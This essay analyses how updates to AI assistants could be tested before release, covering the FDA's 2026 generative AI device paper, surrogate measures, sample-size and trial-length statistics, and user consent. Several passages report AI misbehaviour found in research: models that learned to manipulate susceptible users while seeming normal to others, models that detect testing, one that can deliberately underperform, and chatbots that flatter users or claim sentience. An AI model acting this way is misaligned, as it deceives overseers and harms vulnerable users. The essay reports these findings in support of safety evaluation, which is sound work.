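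None of these studies shows that a version that scores better on a fixed test causes less harm after release. Cheng and colleagues come closest, by linking a measured behaviour to an effect on people. The case for blocking an update over its crisis responses rests mainly on clinicians' judgement that some answers are dangerous. That judgement is reason enough to block an assistant that helps someone plan a suicide, but it is weaker support for blocking one over a small difference in scores.

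### Ratings and benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measure that stands in for the outcome people care about, as tumour size does for survival. Thumbs-up ratings and scores on benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models) play the same role in testing assistants. Drug regulators have learned that a surrogate can improve without patients getting better.

A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer, usually before the user can know whether it was any good. Ratings are even weaker evidence when the model has been trained on them. In simulations by Williams and colleagues (2024), models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else, so an average rating would hardly reveal the problem.

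According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that static benchmarks can establish a baseline for a medical AI device but are not designed to predict how it will behave in changing, real conditions. The results from Bean and colleagues fit that view.

To validate a surrogate, researchers would have to show that an update's effect on the score predicts the size of its effect on the outcome. Showing that people who give more thumbs-up are happier would not be enough. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to several past versions with different sycophancy scores, then ask them weeks later whether they had acted on bad advice or fallen out with someone. If versions with worse scores consistently led to worse outcomes, the developer could use the score to help decide whether to release an update. Researchers would need to repeat the study after a major change in the model or its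 users.

Few developers have published anything like this. Until they do, a rule can still use scores for behaviour that is bad in itself, such as recommending a dangerous dose. Scores used as evidence of a benefit should be treated more cautiously. Developers should also keep at least one measure out of training, because a model can learn to raise a score without improving at what the score is meant to measure.

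### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA faces a version of this problem with medical products built on language models. On 18 August 2026, its device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency is concerned that methods for software with limited inputs and fixed outputs may not suit software that can receive almost any question and answer it in many ways.

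The FDA first assesses risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts. At the low end, it only gives information, such as a heart disease risk score. At higher levels, it directs the user to do something, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The other axis is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the agency's examples of risk. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though the software only displays text in both cases. Software that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

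Some of the FDA's refinements apply directly to assistants. A directive answer is still directive if it adds "talk to your doctor". Patients may be less able than doctors to spot a mistake. A conversation can begin with general information and become more directive, so testers should follow realistic conversations to the end. Telling every user to go to hospital is also a fault.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA did not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or which software counts as a device.

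For evidence before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on the training and licensing of clinicians. A medical school cannot examine a student on every patient they might meet, so it tests knowledge and skills, then supervises practice. The equivalent for software would start with benchmarking, which means testing without patients. By Innolitics' account, the FDA lists ten elements in four groups:

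- Safety covers recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted role under pressure or manipulation, and admitting uncertainty. Refusing too much is a failure too.
- Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication.
- Generalizability covers consistent results across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations, and across groups of patients, including people with different dialects or levels of literacy.
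- Agentic competence applies to software that carries out tasks in several steps. It must plan safely, notice when a tool has failed, and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The developer would set its methods and pass marks in advance. Scorers, whether people or language models, would be independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the device's language model. The test would cover the finished product as users will receive it, not just the underlying model.

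Benchmarking cannot show everything that happens in a clinic, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Testing the software on records of real patients' inputs.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
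4. Review of real cases by clinicians.
5. A prospective study, which follows patients as they use the software and may assign them at random.

Low-risk products might not need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, a study could compare the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The agency also asks how large such studies should be.

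Shadow deployment would transfer easily to assistants. With users' consent, the developer could run a new version on a sample of real messages while those users continued to see the current version's replies. Reviewers could compare the two sets of replies before anyone relied on the new version. After the first reply, however, the conversation would follow the current version's answers, so the method would not show how a user would respond to the new version over ten turns. Comparison with a median clinician would be harder to apply to assistants. It could work for medical questions, but there is no agreed equivalent for conversations in which the assistant acts as a friend.

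Many device makers will build on another company's model and know little about how that company trained it. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary "foundation model device master files". A model developer would send the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, training data, safeguards and known failures in healthcare, and promise to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove that their own products were safe and effective. The FDA recognises that model developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Where one company both trains the model and runs the product, a rule for consumer assistants would have less need of voluntary files, because the rule could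 make disclosure a condition of release.

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring options as repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for a decline in performance.

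Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical AI to market, strongly favours accepting less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and that paying for premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. The first point is sound, particularly for software that changes often. But a lighter review would save Innolitics' clients money and leave patients to bear any harm that happened before monitoring found it. Developers often don't see the harm from an assistant's bad advice, so relying on monitoring is more reasonable for verbosity or excessive refusals than for advice to stop a medicine.

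Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will let later data fill gaps in early evidence. The agency's guidance on high-risk and new kinds of devices has already said this was possible, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

The approach also has almost no track record. The Congressional Research Service and MedTech Dive both found no regulated device that used generative AI, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, a narrow product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. These sources may be counting differently, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational front end to a fixed medical protocol. Official guidance may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

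### What commenters wanted

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, broadly accepted measuring risk on two axes but wanted to limit the effects. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would put the same product in the same place on the grid. The Chamber wanted the grid to guide the amount of evidence without becoming a new classification system. It also objected to the word "competency", because passing a set of tests could imply a general ability that the software does not have, and preferred tests of specific tasks.

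That last disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the FDA's ten elements already include specific tasks, such as calculating a dose for a patient with weak kidneys. But the Chamber is right about the label, because people who heard that an assistant had passed a "competency" test might trust it on subjects that nobody had tested.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argued that the FDA should not presume a product is riskier because patients use it directly. It said the FDA should instead consider whether there are adequate safeguards between the product's output and a clinical decision. That test would be demanding for a consumer assistant, because a person who asks at home whether to double a dose may act on the answer within a minute, with no clinician involved.

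Healthcare providers were more concerned with who should answer for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. Providers have an interest in avoiding liability, but a doctor cannot run 5,000 test conversations before each update, and users of consumer assistants are even less able to do such testing.

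Experts have also questioned the FDA's legal authority over software that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. An earlier request for views had led to a similar dispute. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that the device industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

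A maker normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the product should do. Lenz objected that the FDA discussed how to test generative AI against pass marks but not how a maker should write that specification for software with such varied outputs. This problem affects the design of any release test, and it is harder for a general assistant, whose purpose is even less definite. A rule can partly avoid it by setting a threshold for each of a short list of unacceptable behaviours and leaving the rest of the assistant's quality to the developer.

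### When the test stops measuring the behaviour

A public test and its answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. The FDA lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks, along with saturation, which occurs when most models score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

Developers can also train to the test, deliberately or not. If a team keeps adjusting a model until its sycophancy score improves, it may remove the behaviour only from the kinds of prompt in the test. Choosing the best-scoring of many versions has a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tried 27 model variants on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. With a 95% interval, a version worse by exactly the permitted margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. A developer that tested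 20 such versions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The rule should therefore require developers to report every attempt and to retest the chosen version on new conversations.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use far better than chance, though overall less well than people could. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers suppressed one of its models' internal representation of being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. GPT-6 Astra's ability to deliberately do badly points to the same difficulty. A good score may therefore show how a model behaves in tests rather than in real use. The problem is probably worst for elaborate, artificial scenarios, which crisis tests often resemble, and mildest for ordinary requests.

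Secret test sets prevent memorisation, but they are hard to keep secret because an assistant runs on the developer's computers, which can log every prompt an outside tester sends. A test body could use each set only once, or require the developer to delete the logs and let an auditor check that it has.

Prompts drawn from real use look less like a test and include the misspellings, half-explained problems and changes of subject that test writers leave out. They also contain private information, so developers would need to get consent or carefully remove identifying details. The most revealing conversations, such as those about suicide, are the hardest to make anonymous.

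Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want an update to pass, and they may look for faults that the developer's staff have not considered. Outside testing alone is not enough, because a model can also recognise when an outsider is testing it. But once the update is in use, outside testers can compare its failure rate in the release tests with its failure rate in a sample of real conversations. If an assistant fails 1% of the time in tests and 5% of the time on similar requests from real users, passing that test should not be enough to release the next update.

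## How long testing has to last

A rule that fixes the tests and the pass marks must also specify how long testing lasts. A developer needs time to reach enough users to detect a rare harm, time for slow harms to appear, and time to analyse the results and decide what to do. A widely used assistant can reach enough users in hours, and extra staff can shorten the analysis, but a one-week test cannot show how three months of using a new version affects people.

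### How many users a test needs

Some harms are so unusual that a single case would stand out. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who followed a chatbot's misinformation, replaced salt with sodium bromide, and then developed paranoia and hallucinations.

Suppose that each user has a probability *p* of suffering such a harm during a test, and that *n* people use the new version. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

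$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 3,000 users comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. A developer needs about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, and it also has to hear about the case.

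Most of the harms that worry people about assistants do not stand out in this way. People were lonely, suicidal or deluded before chatbots existed, so one case proves little, and the developer has to compare rates. Let *p*₁ be the rate among users of the old version and *p*₂ the rate among users of the new one, with *n* users in each group, or "arm". Chance alone makes the observed difference vary, with a standard error of:

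$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Researchers usually also want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a rise that truly exists. For that, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting *p*₂ − *p*₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

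$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

By the formula, detecting a doubling of a harm from 0.1% to 0.2% of users takes about 23,500 users per arm. Detecting a rise of a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%, takes about 1.1 million per arm. The second figure is so much larger because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Even if each of them had used it on only one day a week, about 114 million people would have used it on an average day. A trial on 1% of those people would have reached 23,500 people in about half an hour and 1.1 million in about a day. A companion app with 50,000 users could never reach 1.1 million, however long its test lasted.

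### When most alarms are false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some idea of the rates a test would have to detect. Besides the 0.15% of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, it estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. Some people belong to more than one group.

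These figures describe the state of users, and many of the people counted would have been ill or suicidal even without ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Because the figures are weekly rates, a test that compares them has to run for at least a week, even if enough people join on the first day.

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a developer has to rely on a classifier, a program that flags the ones that seem to show a problem. Suppose that a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the affected users, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of the others. At a base rate of 0.15%, it would produce these results for 100,000 users:

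| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected users | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Other users | about 999 | about 98,851 | 99,850 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 alarms (about 12%) are correct. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, comparing it to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is highly accurate.

False alarms also make it harder to compare two versions. If the true rate rose from 0.15% to 0.165%, this classifier would show a rise from about 1.13% to 1.15%. Detecting that would take about 9.9 million users per arm, instead of 1.1 million with a perfect classifier. An update can also change how the classifier performs, for example if a warmer assistant leads people to write more emotionally. If specificity then fell from 99% to 98.9%, the share of flagged users would rise by as much as if true cases had risen by three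 quarters.

Clinicians can remove many false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but this could make the analysis take longer than the data collection. With 1.1 million users per arm, the classifier would flag about 25,000 people in all. At five minutes per person, the review would take about 2,100 hours, or three weeks for a team of 20.

Testing for many harms at once also makes false alarms more likely, as it does for the measures that trigger review. With 20 independent outcomes tested at the 5% level and no real change in any of them, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 20 outcomes. For the harm that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, this raises the number of users needed per arm from 23,500 to about 45,000. Another remedy, which needs fewer users in the first test, is to name one or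 two main outcomes in advance and retest any surprising result among the others on new users.

Checking the results too often also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer that checks a single outcome ten times during a trial, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. It should still check before the end, because it may need to stop a harmful trial, but it should set a stricter threshold for the early checks.

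### Why drug trials last as long as they do

In 1994, drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a safety-testing standard for drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. The FDA published it in 1995 as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety*, and it is known internationally as ICH E1. The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists it as the current version.

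| People | Time on the drug | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any length, including short trials | To measure fairly common harms, such as those affecting 1% of patients within three months |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | To see whether common harms become more or less frequent, and to find delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% |
| 100 | One year | To look for serious harms that begin after six months |

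The six-month group is much larger than the one-year group because evidence suggested that most side effects first occur, and are most frequent, in the first few months. The regulators still wanted some people to take the drug for a year, in case a few serious harms came later. They admitted that they chose the figure of 100 largely by judgement, considering the chance of detecting a harm and what was practical.

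By the rule of three, if none of 100 people suffers serious harm in a year, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%, the figure in the guideline. By the same rule, a harm that affects 0.5% of people has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 600. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to reveal harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

The standard also let companies do some of the work after approval. Japan accepted as few as 500 people in total because it required companies to monitor their drugs after sale. In Europe, a company could submit the one-year results after approval, while in the United States and Japan they were due before approval.

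The guideline calls for more people or longer trials in several situations, at least three of which resemble the case of assistants. The first is a suspicion that harms develop late. The second is a benefit that is small or that rests on a surrogate endpoint, as an assistant's does when the developer measures it by thumbs-up ratings. The third is a harm that adds to an already high background rate, as any effect on loneliness or depression would.

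But the standard is meant for new drugs, and the only really comparable change to an assistant is a new base model. The numbers also reflect the cost of recruiting patients, which constrains a developer with millions of users much less. A test on 100 people could miss a yearly harm rate of 3%, which would affect 24 million of 800 million users.

### How fast harms from assistants develop

Some effects appear within days. In a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). The chatbot had access to earlier conversations, the person's answers to a survey, or no personal information. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and personalisation had no detectable effect on this.

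Personalisation did affect how people took advice. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than the comparison group. Their willingness then grew, fastest in the survey group, and by the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably. A one-session test would have missed this change. The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller effects. Every participant used a chatbot, so the general rise in closeness may partly reflect taking part in a daily study.

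Before the main trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people. Staff who read the conversations noticed that the model sometimes made the exchanges more emotional than necessary, and they rewrote its instructions. A two-day test with a small group can be enough to find a fault that is visible in the text.

A three-week trial found that sycophancy affected people's lives outside the chat. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.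 By the end, the sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

The change in where people turned for advice emerged early and lasted all three weeks, so a shorter trial might have found it. But people's feeling that the chatbot understood them was still growing at the end. The group using the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people. The researchers had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, and they do not know whether the effects would grow or level off over several months.

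Detecting a difference of this size does not require a huge trial. For an outcome measured on a scale, the earlier reasoning gives *n* = 15.7/*d*² people per arm, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. With *d* = 0.2, that is about 390 per arm. For small effects on many users, then, the trial's length is a bigger obstacle than the number of participants.

The strongest case for testing for a month comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute altered a model's internal activity to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more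 engaging out of 100 than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

Meanwhile, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers called signals of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. A developer that chose between these versions after one session would have preferred the warm ones, which were more likely to produce it.

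Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them a month later. In this group, a warm version had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship, whereas four weeks of use increased it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or four weeks, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker than comparisons within them. The dependency pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis, and much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health over the month.

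The OpenAI and MIT trial of 981 ChatGPT users was about as long. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The differences between versions were small. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people using the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than people using text, after adjustment for time spent.

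Across the nine groups, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. They also say that 28 days may be too short to show longer-term effects. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to it for hours.

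Longer trials are possible. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed 977 students through a 12-week programme and for three months afterwards. A conversational AI designed for psychological support reduced anxiety more than group therapy or a waiting list did, and the advantage remained at the end of the study. Benefits can therefore take months to confirm too, although a product built for therapy is weak evidence about a general assistant. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave study of Character.AI users, however, found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. It did not assign anyone to use a companion, so some people may have turned to one because their lives were already getting worse.

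The most severe harms are too rare for any of these trials to detect, and the evidence on their timing comes from individual cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had developed delusional thinking, an average of more than 20,000 messages each. Romantic declarations and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The participants or their families came forward because the participants had suffered harm, so the study can't show how often this happens.

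Some people deteriorate quickly. One woman in the review by Abesadze and colleagues developed delusions after about two sleepless nights of intensive use, while a 19-year-old man got worse over several weeks. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* collected 71 news articles about 36 cases, with periods of use ranging from less than 48 hours to months. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before she went to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so the chatbot may not have been the main cause.

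Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that the risk builds over a long exchange, while the newer multi-turn safety tests tend to stop after five turns. They want researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations, and to collect transcripts from consenting patients and link them to health records. This would help fill the largest gap for anyone setting a testing period, which is that no study has yet measured how the onset of severe harms is distributed over time.

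### What five lengths of test could detect

The effect of a test's length is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose that an update eventually causes a severe and recognisable harm in 1 of every 10,000 users, and that half of the cases begin within 60 days. If half of the remaining cases begin in each 60 days after that, the share that has begun by day *t* is:

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/60}$$

Dividing 30,000 by this share gives the number of users needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The final column is based on the trials and calculations above.

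| Time each person uses the update | Cases begun | Users needed to see one | What else the test could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2% | 1.3 million | Faults that show up often in ordinary conversations, such as GPT-4o's flattery |
| 2 weeks | 15% | 200,000 | A rise in weekly signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.165%, with 1.1 million users per arm and accurate labels; early changes in where people seek advice |
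| 30 days | 29% | 100,000 | Fading novelty and growing attachment, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues; small changes in social satisfaction, with about 390 people per arm |
| 90 days | 65% | 46,000 | Changes in anxiety or wellbeing that take two or three months |
| 6 months | 88% | 34,000 | Whether early effects last; delayed harms that affect at least 0.5% of a group of 600 |

A short test can partly make up for its length by including very many people, provided that some of those affected deteriorate early. OpenAI could easily give an update to 1.3 million people for two days. But if nobody became ill before day 30, a two-week test would include no cases, even if every user took part. Someone also has to notice the cases, and a person who has become deluded may be delighted with the assistant and not report a problem.

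Two days of testing with a better measure would probably have been enough to catch the sycophantic update of April 2025, which OpenAI's staff recognised as faulty within three days. But at GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, OpenAI would have had two more updates ready before a six-month test of one had ended.

For an update that changes an assistant's personality, 30 days of testing is a defensible minimum before full release. Four-week trials have shown changes in attachment that a single session would not reveal. The argument for 90 days rests mainly on case reports and the comparison with drugs, and must be weighed against the drawbacks of delaying release. A narrow correction to factual answers should need much less time.

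### Days, users or both

If a rule set only the number of days, a developer could test an update on 200 people for a month. Even if none of them were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be 1.5%. If a rule set only the total exposure, such as 30,000 user-days, a developer could meet it by testing the update on 1,000 people for 30 days or on 30,000 people for one day. A large developer could therefore finish testing in a day and learn nothing about harms that take longer to appear.

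The drug standard avoids both problems by stating how many people must complete each length of time. A version for a personality update at a large assistant might look like this:

- 30,000 people use the update for a week. If there are no cases of a recognisable severe harm, its rate over that week is probably below 1 in 10,000.
- 3,000 of them continue for 30 days, which would put the limit for that period at 1 in 1,000.
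- 1,000 of them continue for 90 days, which would put it at 3 in 1,000. The developer could release the update after the 30-day results and report these later, as European regulators allowed for one-year drug data.

These numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to adjust them to the harm and the size of the product. A small developer could test with fewer people for the same number of days, but it could detect only more common harms. The time should run from each person's first use, because in a gradual rollout, most people in a test that began 30 days ago may have joined last week.

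The amount of use matters too. Five minutes a day for 28 days adds up to less than two and a half hours, which some people spend with a chatbot in one evening. A rule could require that a minimum share of participants come from the heaviest tenth of users. Otherwise a developer could complete 30 days of testing without exposing anyone to the long conversations in which the worst reported cases developed.

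### Consent and the people in the test

A test on users may cause the harm it is meant to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, a developer has to expose 30,000 people and will, on average, harm three of them. In the suicidal planning example, where the rate rises from 0.15% to 0.165%, about 165 more people in the group using the new version would show signs of such planning. Releasing the same update to 800 million users without a test would add about 120,000 such people a week. It is therefore better to test on a small share of users first, once the offline tests are complete.

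The longer trials included precautions that are not routine in A/B tests. Ibrahim and colleagues had approval from Stanford's ethics board and obtained informed consent, although participants did not know which version they had. Akbulut and colleagues used an internal ethics board, explained the study's purpose and groups to all participants at the end, and let them ask for their data to be removed. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout.

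American rules on research ethics mainly cover studies that the federal government conducts or funds, so a company's own product tests usually fall outside them. A developer can argue that users accepted its terms of service and that testing different versions is a normal part of running software. This argument is persuasive for a test of a new button, but much less so for a month-long test of whether a warmer personality makes people dependent.

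Asking for consent can bias the results, because volunteers may be healthier or more cautious than other users, and people who know they are in a study may behave differently. Ibrahim and colleagues found that effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, which gives some reassurance that ordinary volunteers can reveal effects on ordinary users. But ordinary volunteers cannot show the effects on someone close to a psychotic episode, who may be unable to give valid consent.

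A rule could allow short tests of low-risk changes if the developer tells users about them and makes it easy to opt out. For tests that last more than a week or aim to measure mental health, it could require adult volunteers, independent ethics review, someone to contact participants who seem to be in danger, and criteria set in advance for stopping the test. Excluding children and people in crisis protects them during the test, but they then first encounter the update at release. The developer could keep users it knows to be under 18 on the old version until it has results from adults, though teenagers may respond differently.

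## What delay costs and who escapes the rule

A 30-day test keeps an update from most users for a month, whether the update is harmful or good. Whoever decides on a release can err by letting through something harmful or by holding back something useful. A stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time to collect.

### Why one error attracts more blame

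Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who blocked thalidomide because its maker had not tested it adequately. Officials get no such recognition for approving a good drug six months early, because the patients it saves never learn that a delay would have killed them. The victims of a bad approval can be identified, and Congress can hold hearings about them.

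The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that fear of such blame has made the FDA too cautious. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay prompted by Kevin Hassett's remarks of May 2026, uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who die while effective treatments are delayed. It attributes thousands of deaths a year to delays to beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, but doesn't name the experts behind that estimate.

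Harm from an AI assistant and harm from delaying a better version can both be hard to detect. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with a later illness, and someone who would have received better advice from a delayed update will not know what they missed. A regulator would probably still face more pressure over a death that followed an approved update than over a death that an unapproved update might have prevented.

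### The argument over the 1962 drug law

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of withholding drugs. It studied the law that made companies prove a drug was effective before selling it, and counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a chemical never marketed before. About 41 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

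To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared each year without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall from that figure to the law.

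The missing drugs would be no loss if they didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if many of the earlier drugs had been useless, demand for them would have fallen as doctors gained experience, but he found no such fall. He concluded that the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. In Seidman's summary, the law saved them roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but they lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition.

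In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his equation could not explain. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Even without the law, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies warier, and advances in toxicology might have made testing more expensive. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, although Peltzman's equation accounted for that drop.

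Peltzman's comparison with Britain suggests a somewhat smaller effect than his equation does. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. His equation implied a fall of 66% for the same period. The 54% figure may be too low, because British companies also dropped drugs that were too expensive to get approved in America. The law probably caused much of the decline, but he did not show that it caused all of it.

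American patients also waited longer for some drugs that did reach the market, a delay known as the drug lag. Regulation's *Rx* (1979) compared nine treatment areas from 1962 to early 1979 and found that three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States.

The comparison with Europe has since reversed. For cancer drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, the median review took 200 days at the FDA and 426 days in Europe, according to *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials*. Two researchers quoted by Mezher (2017) in *Is FDA Too Slow?* pointed out that companies also add delays between finishing a trial and submitting the results. So a regulator can review drugs much faster, and patients may still wait years for the trials.

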